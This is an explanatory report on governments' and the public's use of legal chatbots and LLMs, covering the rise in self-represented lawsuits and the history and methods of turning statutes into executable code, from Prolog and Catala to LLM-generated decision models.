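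Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000 and the city had taken it down by 4 February. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed the whole MyCity project poorly and spent $100 million on it.

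Other governments still want legal chatbots. That same month, Stokel-Walker reported that the European Commission was seeking suppliers of multilingual chatbots to help people navigate the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. A regulator that can offer a chatbot has less reason to make the law easy to follow, though nobody has shown that the Commission reasons this way.

### Drafting regulations with Gemini

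Agencies have also started using LLMs to write regulations. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft its rules with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft. He wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days, and said they needed only to be "good enough". According to one staff member, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

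At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than a hundred staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One attendee said it seemed to be missing the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself rather than the explanation that accompanies it.

An agency's explanation for a rule still matters because courts can strike the rule down if the reasoning contains factual or logical errors, as Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. An agency that publishes a plausible justification without checking it could spend months on a rule and then lose in court. The department also has fewer people to check its reasoning, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than a hundred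 lawyers, since Donald Trump returned to office.

Ascher, policy counsel at the group Governing for Impact, doesn't object to all use of AI in rulemaking. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), he proposes that agencies avoid LLMs wherever checking the output would take about as much work as doing the task. A lawyer can check an LLM's conclusion that a rule is consistent with one court decision by reading that decision. But to check that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision, the lawyer would have to repeat the research.

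Using machines to read public comments is a borderline case. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The checking time comes to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have relied on samples or summaries. Ascher suggests testing such tools on old consultations where officials have already read every response.

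Nobody yet knows whether AI drafting will produce more regulation. It reduces the work of writing new rules, but also of repealing old ones, because a repeal needs a written justification too. The Trump administration mostly wants repeals, though a later administration may not.

### Who asks chatbots about the law

About half of American adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, though not necessarily for legal questions, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The best figure on legal use comes from Britain, where the legal charity JUSTICE and a research group, the Administrative Fairness Lab, found that one in six people who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot to discuss it or draft a complaint. Data collection ended in January 2026, according to Artificial Lawyer's *1/4 of Young People Use AI For Their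 Legal Needs* (2026).

People commonly asked chatbots to explain legal jargon, write complaints and emails, and offer reassurance. They also used them to check their lawyers' advice. According to New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos*, users were more likely than others to be young, male and employed, and to also go to an advice charity. Many therefore used chatbots in addition to human help. Advice charities reportedly struggle with the large number of AI-written documents that clients now bring in.

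Surveys about what people would do give higher numbers. In Kolmogorov Law's *The AI trust gap* (2026), 42% of 1,000 American adults said they would use AI before contacting a lawyer. A law firm published that poll, and the question was hypothetical, so the British figure is a better guide to behaviour.

Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans in June 2025 how much risk they would accept. Participants read a story in which a landlord and a tenant each consult an AI about their rights. When the two can't agree, a second AI settles the case without a human judge. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits of each use outweighed the risks.

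The averages were 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for settling the dispute, both slightly favourable. Their similarity is surprising, because the EU's AI Act treats settling disputes as high-risk and giving advice as much less risky. However, the story was about a rent dispute, and people might have been stricter if the AI had been deciding custody of a child.

People's reasons differed more than their ratings. AI errors were the most common worry both for settling disputes and for giving advice. The lack of a human element came second for disputes and third for advice, behind gaps in what the AI knew. Some also pointed out that a user might describe only their own side and get one-sided advice. The main benefits people expected were help with procedure and savings of time and money.

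People who thought AI was fair were more willing to accept the risks, while opinions of the German legal system made no measurable difference. The study therefore gives no sign that people accept legal AI because they have lost faith in the courts. Together, all the factors explained only about 11% of the variation in the ratings.

### More people suing without lawyers

Court records suggest that some people go to court without a lawyer after getting an answer from a machine. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for a steady 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 before 2023, while the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson,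 2026) found a similar rise in a somewhat different set of cases, with the share reaching 22.3% by the last quarter of that year.

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. But the timing is consistent with that explanation, and in all but six states the 2025 count exceeded the highest annual count before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 200 complaints from each year, including some written by lawyers. It flagged 1 of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025, and 18% of those from early 2026.

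AI-written text doesn't seem to account for the whole rise. The 41,490 self-represented cases in fiscal 2025 exceeded the old average by 18,280, or about 44% of the 2025 total. In civil rights and some other statutory cases, Cohen-Sasson found signs of AI drafting in 13.9% of the complaints that people had written without a court form. That figure covers the whole period since ChatGPT's release, so the recent share is probably higher. Some people may also have asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then written the complaint themselves. Something besides AI may also have contributed.

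The growth was mostly in types of case where many people already represented themselves, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, with almost none in patent and securities cases. This fits poorly with the theory that complex law drives people to machines, because patent and securities law are among the most technical areas. Price and the effort of drafting explain the pattern better. A chatbot can turn a grievance into a passable complaint in an evening, but it can't easily handle the years of expert evidence in a patent case.

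#### What happened to the cases

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days:

| Outcome | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

If AI had mainly encouraged hopeless cases, dismissals should have risen more than this. Cohen-Sasson, however, found that among recent complaints, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with signs of AI drafting and 53.6% of the rest. The AI-drafted complaints looked more professional because they cited more legal authorities, but they were no more likely to win. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs*, whose author worked at a Minneapolis firm that defends such cases, also describes polished filings with unsound law.

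The two findings are compatible because Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases from before and after AI arrived, while Cohen-Sasson compares recent complaints with each other. AI may make complaints worse, or it may attract newcomers who would have done badly anyway. Complaints with signs of AI did come disproportionately from first-time filers.

The percentages stayed similar while the number of cases grew sharply, so more people also got something from their cases. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Whether the extra settlements justify the extra dismissals depends partly on what the settlements were worth, which the data don't show.

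The public's use of AI creates more work for courts and opponents. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and scheduled events) per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Entries per self-represented case rose by 38%, compared with 23% in cases with lawyers. If judges respond by using more AI, as the founder of Learned Hand urges, reliance on machines can spread from the public to the courts even if the law becomes no more complex.

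### How accurate are the answers?

Chatbots' accuracy on legal questions depends on the task. Shah and Levy note that GPT-4, at its release in 2023, averaged 90% on LegalBench's questions about what follows from a rule, but 75% on its interpretation questions. The leading models now score close to 90% overall, but commercial legal search tools did far worse on Afane and colleagues' questions about state unemployment law.

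Tax is harder in one respect, because a mistake early in a return carries through to the final figure. The SARA dataset, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published in 2020, contains 376 short cases to decide under sections of the US tax code. In 2023 they found that GPT-3 did better on it than earlier systems but still made clear mistakes. It also did poorly on simple statutes they had invented, which suggests that its answers on the tax code came partly from memorized text rather than from the wording it was given.

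TaxCalcBench, a benchmark from the tax software company Column Tax, gives a model all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple federal tax returns and checks each return line by line. In July 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got fewer than a third of them completely right. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this result is a poor guide to what a chatbot can do in late 2026. A chatbot could also avoid many of these errors by passing the figures to ordinary tax software, which already does the arithmetic reliably.

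Test questions also include all the relevant facts, but real users leave some out, often because they don't know which ones matter. The JUSTICE report warns that a chatbot's friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs. A tenant who writes "my landlord is illegally keeping my deposit" has put a legal conclusion in the question, and the chatbot may accept it.

Invented citations are another risk, even for lawyers. A Los Angeles lawyer was fined in 2025 for a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone without a lawyer is less likely to have access to a legal database or to know that the citations need checking. Shah and Levy plan to measure how often the new complaints cite cases that don't exist.

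### Compared with having no lawyer

Many people never had the good lawyer that critics often compare a chatbot with. Their alternative was to guess, ask a friend or give up. Official help could be hard to get, and around the start of 2022 a caller to the IRS had about a one in nine chance of getting an answer. Guessing is also unreliable. In Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiment, ordinary people did far worse than LLMs.

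A chatbot made it possible for Nan Zhong and his son to sue. In early 2025, they used AI to draft and file lawsuits about the treatment of Asian American applicants, and they have had some early success. Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, calls AI "a game changer" in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

Zhong is also a software engineering manager at Google, so he isn't typical of people who can't get legal help. Cohen-Sasson found that the growth in self-represented cases doesn't closely track which groups have the least money. The self-represented share even fell in Social Security and immigration cases. Chatbots may be improving access to the courts mainly for people who were already fairly confident with forms and computers.

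Whether a fallible answer is better than none also depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose a landlord wrongly keeps a tenant's $800 deposit, and it costs $80 to make a claim. Without advice she would let it go. If a chatbot tells her to claim, and p is the chance that it is right, following the advice is worth on average

800p − 80

This is positive whenever p is above 10%, so even a rather unreliable chatbot would help her.

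Now suppose she asks whether she can stop paying rent until the landlord makes repairs that are worth $800 to her. If the chatbot wrongly says yes, she could be evicted, at a cost of say $8,000. Following the advice is then worth

800p − 8,000(1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above about 91%. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time would gain her $560 on average in the first case and lose her $960 in the second.

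The case for legal chatbots is therefore strongest where people would otherwise give up something they are entitled to, such as a deposit, a benefit or a tax credit. It is weakest where the chatbot's advice leads someone to abandon a safe course, as New York's chatbot did when it told employers they could take their workers' tips.

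## How is a law turned into code, and what gets changed on the way?

The tax agency's online assistant can answer a question about a swimming scholarship only because someone turned the tax rules into questions, branches and answers. Whoever does this has to settle points the statute leaves open, and the program then applies those choices to everyone who uses it.

Some legal software needs only machine-readable law, which is legal text with labels that let a program find its parts and cross-references. Ma and Wilson's *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) traces one common set of labels, Akoma Ntoso, to a United Nations project to improve the information systems of African parliaments. A program can use the labels to find section 4(b), but it can't use them to work out whether that section applies to a particular person. Answering that question requires machine-executable law, which is legal logic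 written as code that a computer can run on the facts of a case.

### Coding the British Nationality Act

In the best-known early attempt, a group at Imperial College London coded most of a new statute on who is a British citizen in 1983. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that the group chose the act partly because it was fairly self-contained and no court decisions had complicated it yet. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help.

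The act's first subsection, on people born in the United Kingdom, shows the steps involved:

1. Identify the output, which here is whether a person is a British citizen.
2. List the conditions. The person must have been born in the UK on or after 1 January 1983, and at that time the mother or father must have been a British citizen or settled in the UK.
3. Look through the rest of the act for definitions and exceptions that affect those conditions, such as what "settled" means.
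4. Choose a representation. The group used Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of rules of the form "A if B and C".
5. Link each rule to the text. Each of their rules names the subsection it comes from, so the program can cite it.
6. Test the program on real and invented people.

In slightly simplified form, the coded subsection looks like this:

> x is a British citizen if
> x was born in the UK, and
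> x was born on or after 1 January 1983, and
> x has a parent who was then a citizen or settled in the UK.

To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program looks for a rule with that conclusion and checks its conditions one by one. If a fact is missing, such as who Peter's father is, the program prompts the user for it. The user can ask why the program needs the fact, or how it reached its answer.

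A law can also be represented as a tree of yes-or-no questions, which lawyers can draw and read themselves. A paper on inheritance law in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) does this for the rules on who may make a will. Sergot and colleagues considered such trees but pointed out that a tree handles only the kind of question its author had in mind, while logical rules can also reveal consequences that nobody was looking for. This can help drafters test a law before it takes effect. Home Office officials who had helped draft the act made a similar point when they saw the program in January 1984.

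The group could not complete the six steps in a single pass. A later subsection covers people who do *not* qualify under the first two, so the program had to record which provision made someone a citizen, and when. Another section says that a man is the "father" only of his legitimate children, and another says that children can become legitimate when their parents marry. The group therefore had to replace "parent" with "parent on a given date" and change every rule that used the word. Once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy was "largely a matter of luck".

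### What the act left open

The act treats an abandoned newborn found in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Its wording suggests that the baby becomes a citizen at birth, but nobody knows exactly when a foundling was born, so the group used the day of discovery instead. The two dates usually differ by a few days at most, but the program applies the group's choice to every foundling.

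Coding this provision also exposed a case that the act did not cover. If the parents turned up later and neither was a citizen or settled in the UK, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that the child was British. Sergot and colleagues suspected that the act's drafters had not thought of this.

Foundlings also caused a problem with the logic. Prolog normally treats a statement it can't prove as false. This works well for exceptions. If nothing shows that Peter has renounced his citizenship, the program assumes he hasn't. But if a foundling's parents are unknown, the program can't prove that either was a citizen, so it concludes that neither was and denies the baby citizenship. Parliament intended these babies to be citizens, so the group got round the problem by having the program ask the user.

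Users also had to interpret vague terms themselves. The act requires some applicants to be of "good character" but doesn't define the term, so the program could only give a qualified answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". This answer makes the condition explicit but leaves the hardest part of the case undecided. The tax agency's assistant also left a swimmer's parents to decide what counted as a "service", but did so less openly.

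Sergot and colleagues claimed to have automated only the mechanical application of rules, not legal reasoning in general. They also found less ambiguity than they expected, and thought the intended meaning was usually easy to identify. But their team didn't include a lawyer, so they may have missed some ambiguities. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, classes the program as a proof of concept in its assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022).

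Large organisations never widely adopted this approach. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) cites the legal scholar Philip Leith for the reasons, which include the difficulty of translating law into code and the social gap between lawyers and programmers. The paper's own project tries to address both.

### Why statutes need default logic

Statutes usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later. Ordinary logic handles this badly because a new fact can never cancel an earlier conclusion. Suppose a statute says that a person who sells her home pays no tax on the gain, and a later paragraph says that she does pay if she sold another home the year before. Treated as logical statements, the two rules imply that a woman who sold a home in each year both owes tax and doesn't owe it.

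A coder can avoid the contradiction by writing every exception into the general rule. But the rule then becomes a long list of conditions from all over the statute, and the coder has to rewrite it whenever the legislature adds an exception.

Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a general rule give way instead. A default has the form

a : b / c

which means "if a is true, and b is consistent with everything known, conclude c". In the example, a is "she sold her home", b is "she did not sell another home last year" and c is "the gain is tax-free". The program concludes c until it learns of the other sale, and then withdraws it. A refinement called prioritised default logic also ranks the rules, so that the program knows which one prevails when two apply. According to Merigoux and colleagues, the American law professor Sarah Lawsky has argued that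 this version fits statutes best.

Catala, a programming language developed with Lawsky and other lawyers, uses a restricted version of default logic. The coder copies a paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the corresponding code directly below, so that anyone amending the paragraph can see which code to change. For each amount the law defines, the coder gives a general value and marks any others as exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses it. If none does, the program uses the general value. If two apply and neither ranks above the other, the program stops and reports an error, because either the coder forgot a priority or the law is contradictory.

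### Selling a house

Merigoux and colleagues use section 121 of the US tax code as their main example. It lets people exclude some of the gain from selling their home from their taxable income. A lawyer who worked with them considered it one of the hardest sections in the code, although the arithmetic is easy:

taxable gain = gain − the smaller of (gain, cap)

The difficulty is finding the cap, because the subsection that grants the exemption doesn't mention it. Subsection (a) exempts the gain if the seller owned the property and used it as a main home for at least two of the previous five years. The next subsection limits the exemption to $250,000, or $500,000 for a married couple filing jointly if either spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither has used the exemption for another sale in the past two years.

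If a couple doesn't meet those conditions, their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if they had never married. A widow or widower who hasn't remarried keeps the $500,000 limit for two years after the spouse's death, as long as the couple qualified for it just before the death.

Suppose Ana sells a house for $420,000 more than she paid. She has owned and lived in it for the past three years, and hasn't sold another home.

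| Ana's situation | Cap | Taxable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single | $250,000 | $170,000 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who has lived there for 30 months | $500,000 | $0 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who has lived there for 18 months | $250,000 + $0 | $170,000 |
| Files jointly with Ben, who has lived there for 30 months but used the exemption on another home 14 months ago | $250,000 + $0 | $170,000 |
| Ben died 20 months ago, after they had qualified for the higher cap | $500,000 | $0 |
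| The same, but Ben died 25 months ago | $250,000 | $170,000 |

In Catala, the cap is $250,000 by default, with an exception that makes it $500,000 for couples who meet the three conditions. If the coder forgot to mark the $500,000 as an exception, the cap would have two values for the couple in the second row, and the program would stop. In the third row, the program has to run the single person's rules twice, as if Ana and Ben had never married. A program based on subsection (a) alone would exempt the whole $420,000 in every row.

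The coders also had to decide things that the statute doesn't spell out. Following a tax regulation, they counted "2 years" as 730 days, which is a day less than two calendar years if there is a leap day in between. They also decided that a person doesn't have to own the home and live in it at the same time. So someone could rent a flat as a home for two years, then buy it, move out and own it for two more, and still qualify.

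Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with lawyers to code the parts of section 121 in the table, about 15% of the section's text. They estimate that a small team could code the entire tax code in a few years. They also coded the whole of the French family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code. They compared their version with the code behind the official online simulator and found that the simulator left out a special rule for one-child families in overseas territories.

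### What a proof can't check

Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant, software for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the most delicate step in converting Catala code into a form that ordinary programming languages can run. The proof rules out one source of error, but it doesn't show that the Catala code matches the statute. Sergot and colleagues had made the same point about their own rules by comparing them to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms, but they can't justify the axioms as rigorously.

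So someone who knows the law has to read the code. To see if lawyers could do this, Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law graduates with no programming experience a short introduction and the code for subsection (a), in which they had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question session, seven of the students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Two of those seven had spotted the bug. Merigoux and colleagues call this "very encouraging" for people with two hours' training, and they may be right, but the other five had approved code with a mistake in it.

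In the French agencies that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers describe the law in ordinary prose and programmers write code from that description, often without ever looking at the statute. The descriptions are ambiguous, so the programmers spend hours on the phone with the lawyers.

### Same law, different programs

Experiments suggest that competent people coding the same law write programs that give different answers, even when the law is as simple as a speed limit. Coding a law therefore seems to be more than a technical task.

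Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog. Each programmer worked separately and wrote a program to issue tickets for the drive. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay and colleagues report that some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

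The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, so their disagreement was over what counts as an offence. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) explains that they had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a continuous stretch of speeding as one.

The way a programmer interprets a speeding law can change how many tickets a driver gets. In an invented example, a car travels at 53 km/h in a 50 km/h zone for a minute, except for two seconds in the middle when it slows to 49. A sensor records its speed once per second. A program that tickets every reading over the limit issues 58 tickets. One that tickets each unbroken stretch of speeding issues two, and one that tickets each journey issues one. A program that allows a margin of 5 km/h, as a police officer might, issues none. An officer with a speed gun rarely has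 to choose between these interpretations, because the officer sees the car only once.

Shay and colleagues gave one group of programmers a specification that lawyers had reviewed. Their results varied less, but they still varied.

These programmers had no legal training, so lawyers might agree more. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, tested this over two weeks by having several legally trained people independently code the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. When the coders agreed on the key legal terms beforehand, their programs became more alike, but the coders still interpreted some provisions differently. A later article on the experiment, *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024), recommends checking such code both by hand and with automated tools.

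Agreement on terms helps because a coder has to decide how finely to divide the text. One coder might treat "makes a copy for private study" as a single condition, while another might split it into making a copy and the purpose of copying. Both programs might be correct, but users would answer different questions in each, and someone who copied an article partly for study and partly for work could get a different result from each program.

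Nel Escher and colleagues tested whether it helps to put lawyers and programmers on the same team. An early account of the work, *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, reports "considerable variation" in how legal experts and programmers understood the task. In the full study, *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), fifteen teams turned a bankruptcy statute into software that advises ordinary people. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six also included legal experts. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, including those from the mixed teams. The tools tended to apply the law too harshly, and the participants didn't notice their mistakes.

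This study was small and its teams were not professional developers of legal software, so its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for government systems. But it suggests that including a lawyer on the team is not enough to prevent errors. It also changes how to interpret the other two experiments. Some of the differences between programs in those experiments could be reasonable disagreements about an unclear law, but a bankruptcy tool that turns away people who qualify is wrong.

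Car makers face a similar problem. In another paper from Borges and colleagues' volume, engineers at the German Aerospace Center report on formalising part of the German road traffic act for self-driving cars. They call it the "congruence problem", meaning that the rule as the car's software applies it has to match a court's reading of it.

### Which differences could better drafting remove?

Some differences between programs come from unclear sentence structure in the law, and drafters could prevent most of these. Layman Allen, an American law professor, began arguing in the 1950s that they should use symbolic logic to do so. Ma and Wilson describe his analysis of the word "unless". For example, the rule "A tenant may not keep a dog unless the landlord agrees" clearly bans dogs when the landlord has not agreed. It is unclear whether the rule also allows a tenant to keep a dog whenever the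 landlord *has* agreed, whatever the building's other rules say. Someone reading the rule can leave that question open, but a programmer has to settle it before the program can answer tenants "yes" or "no".

The number of possible readings doubles with each conditional link that could work in one direction or both, so a provision with three such links has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings. Allen found eight in a single section of a uniform American law on sales. Courts tended to adopt only one of them, because other sections made the meaning clear. A coder who read that section alone would not have had that context.

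Other differences come from details that the legislature never supplied. For example, it never specified whether a minute of speeding is one offence or 58, or the date on which a foundling becomes British, though it could settle either question in a sentence.

Open texture, the uncertainty about whether a general word covers an unusual case, is harder to remove. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and that they haven't decided what they want in situations they never imagined. A council that banned vehicles from a park in 1960 had no view on electric scooters. It could add scooters to a list of banned vehicles today, but next year someone might arrive on a device the list doesn't mention, such as a motorised suitcase.

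A coder can always replace a vague term with a precise one so that the program gives a definite answer, but this changes the law. Lawyers would say the coder has turned a standard into a rule. If the program counts a foundling as "newborn" only up to 28 days, a baby found at 30 days loses the act's protection. If it defines "good character" as having no criminal conviction in the past ten years, it approves a man who has defrauded his neighbours without being caught and rejects a woman with one conviction from a protest nine years ago. An official applying the original words could have rejected the man and approved the woman.

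Legislatures sometimes make that change themselves, often for good reasons. But when a coder makes it, nobody has voted for the 28 days. Ma and Wilson point out that unclear sentence structure is usually an accident, while vague wording is often deliberate. Making the structure explicit in code therefore helps express what the legislature meant, but giving a vague word a precise meaning may override it.

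Researchers have come to accept that coding involves this kind of interpretation. According to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, people used to see coding as a largely literal translation, in which each piece of code mirrors a piece of text. More recently, researchers have questioned this approach and looked for ways to interpret the law that keep the code closer to the law's meaning. In "Rules as Code", the goal is to write legislation in executable form, ideally while drafters are still working on the text and can fix the problems that coding reveals.

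### Can an LLM do the translation?

Coding laws by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using LLMs instead. The most realistic test uses the Omgevingsloket, a Dutch government website where people check whether they need a permit for something like a wind turbine. Experts coded the site's decision models by hand. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produce its own versions of 95 of them from the legal text.

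Each prompt included the relevant legal text and one example of a finished model. Some prompts also labelled who does what to whom in the text, some listed the new model's inputs and possible outputs, and some did both. GPT-5.1 generated 1,900 models in total, using four kinds of prompt and making five attempts with each.

Graus could compare answers directly for only 58 of the 95 models, and only when the prompt had specified the inputs and outputs. The generated models gave the same answer as the official ones in 51% to 53% of test scenarios on average. They matched more often when checking whether an application was complete (about 60%) than when deciding whether someone needed a permit (about 41%).

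Several features of the test make this apparently poor result hard to interpret. Graus had switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning, which probably lowered the score, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Of the 24 models that determine which rules apply, 17 contained a placeholder that is always false. Excluding those raised the group's average to 57% with the fullest prompt.

However, GPT-5.1 had a good deal of help. A human had already decided which facts mattered and what results were possible, which is a large part of interpreting a law.

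The scoring could also make a bad model look good, because it gave every combination of facts equal weight. One of the official models decides whether the owner of a wind turbine has to notify the authorities. The duty applies only if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, is not part of a farm of three or more, and is not in the North Sea. Four yes-or-no questions give 16 combinations, and the duty applies in one of them. A program that always answered "no" would be right in 15 out of 16 cases, or 94%, but wrong for every owner who has to notify.

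GPT-5.1 was also inconsistent. In at least one of five attempts with the fullest prompt, it matched the official model perfectly for 19 of the 58, and at least 90% of the time for 29. But Graus could identify the best attempt only by comparing it with the official model, which an agency coding a new law would not have.

The structure of the generated code is also not much help in judging whether it gives the right answers. One model, on noise from wind turbines, closely resembled the official version but gave the same answer in only 30% of scenarios. Another, on alarm systems, was right every time, although it looked quite different. It left out steps that pass a value along unchanged, which make up about half of the official models.

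Complex text seemed to make the task harder. Among the models that decide which rules apply, those based on the longest sentences resembled the official versions much less (0.22, where 1 is identical) than those based on the shortest (0.56). Similarity also fell from 0.60 to 0.37 as the number of cross-references rose. Lower similarity may not mean lower accuracy, since a model can differ from the official version and still be right, as in the alarm example. If it does, LLMs will do worst on the laws that people most want help with.

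Each official model contains one team's reading of the law, so it is imperfect evidence of what the law means. Nobody has checked how often a second team of Dutch experts would get the same answers as the first. Given the experiments with human coders, complete agreement seems unlikely, and without knowing the actual rate it's hard to know how far GPT-5.1 fell short of people.

### Checking an LLM's code

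Some researchers try to improve the results by having software check the code. In *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026), one LLM component turns a regulation into code and another reviews it. The reviewer scores the code out of five on each of five criteria, such as whether it includes every exception and whether a user could answer each condition with "yes" or "no". The first component then revises the code up to ten times, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

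In one case, an organisation passed 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. Korean privacy law requires such details to be available at any time. An LLM that reasoned in ordinary prose concluded that the organisation had complied because it had published them. The coded version checked the timing separately and found the sixteen-month gap.

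On privacy and AI regulations from the European Union and Korea, the system beat its competitors by 3.1 to 12.3 points on a measure that combines precision and recall. On US telemarketing rules and federal tax law, its lead over strong reasoning models and similar systems was less than 1.5 points. Turning the law into code seems to help by forcing the system to consider each condition. But the reviewer's judgment doesn't prove that the code is correct, because incorrect code can get full marks if both components misread an exception in the same way.

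Ordinary software tests have a similar limit. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (Singhal and Breaux, 2025) used an LLM to turn data breach laws from thirteen US states into Python code, which passed 89.4% of the paper's tests. That is far higher than Graus's 51% to 53%, but the tests measured something easier. They checked whether the code correctly recorded the parts of each provision, such as who has a duty and which other provision it refers to. Maryland, for example, lets a company delay telling customers about a breach while the police are investigating. The tests could confirm that the code labels this as a permission and links it to the right subsection, but not that it would calculate the right notification date for a particular company.

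The most worrying mistakes are in code that runs without errors. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) asked GPT-4 to translate four legal statements into a formal logic of obligations and permissions. Three of the four translations ran and looked plausible but contained the wrong rule. Two of those three imposed a duty on the wrong people, and in one of these, GPT-4's comments in the code described the correct result. With only four statements and an old model, the test is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, but it shows why checking that the code runs, or even reading the comments, isn't enough.

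Because LLMs are cheap to run, an agency could have several of them code the same statute independently, then run every version on every combination of facts. A lawyer would check the statute's text wherever the answers differed. Some differences would come from errors and others from unclear passages in the statute, which the agency could report to the legislature. But the models learn from much the same text and may all make the same mistake, so a lawyer would still have to check a sample of the cases in which they agree.

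## Should governments publish official executable versions of their laws?

Anyone who turns a law into code has to interpret it, and competent people interpret it differently. Each tax agency, bank and software company now does this for itself, usually out of public view. Several governments are considering whether to publish one executable version for everyone to use.

### Labels, parallel code, or code as the law

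"Rules as Code" refers to proposals that would change the law to very different degrees. The mildest is to publish the text with labels, using a format such as Akoma Ntoso, so that a reader can search only section headings or see which parts of a statute were in force on a given date. The UK already publishes most of its legislation this way, and drafters there and at the European Commission use software that adds the labels as they type.

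In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Diver considers labelling legal text nearly harmless, because the labels describe the text's structure and not its meaning. Diver searched a legal database for a case where the parties disputed whether a piece of text was a "section", and found none. The label for the date a provision took effect needs the most care, since a mistake could lead someone to follow the wrong law.

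A more ambitious proposal is parallel code, an executable version of the law that the state publishes beside the binding text. In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a consultation on this idea under the name Law as Code. Under its definition, the state authorises the code and links it to the text, but only the text is binding, and the code does not decide individual cases. The code must mark where the law calls for judgement, so an official would still decide whether someone is of "good character", for example.

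The most radical proposal is to enact the code itself and have a computer generate the English version from it. According to CRLP, the Computer-Readable Legislation Project in Jersey's drafting office, only a minority of people in the field want this. Officials would read the code while the public read the English, and the two groups would follow different rules wherever the versions differed. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Introductory Address*, thinks law of this kind has no future in constitutional democracies. The serious disagreement is about parallel code.

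### The case for a shared version

Governments can't prevent people from coding the law, because modern organisations need software to comply with it. *Cracking the Code*, an OECD working paper (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), points out that almost every organisation subject to regulation holds its own coded copy of the rules, and that a company's overseas branches may each have another. Each organisation pays to translate the rules into code, makes its own mistakes and has to notice when the law changes.

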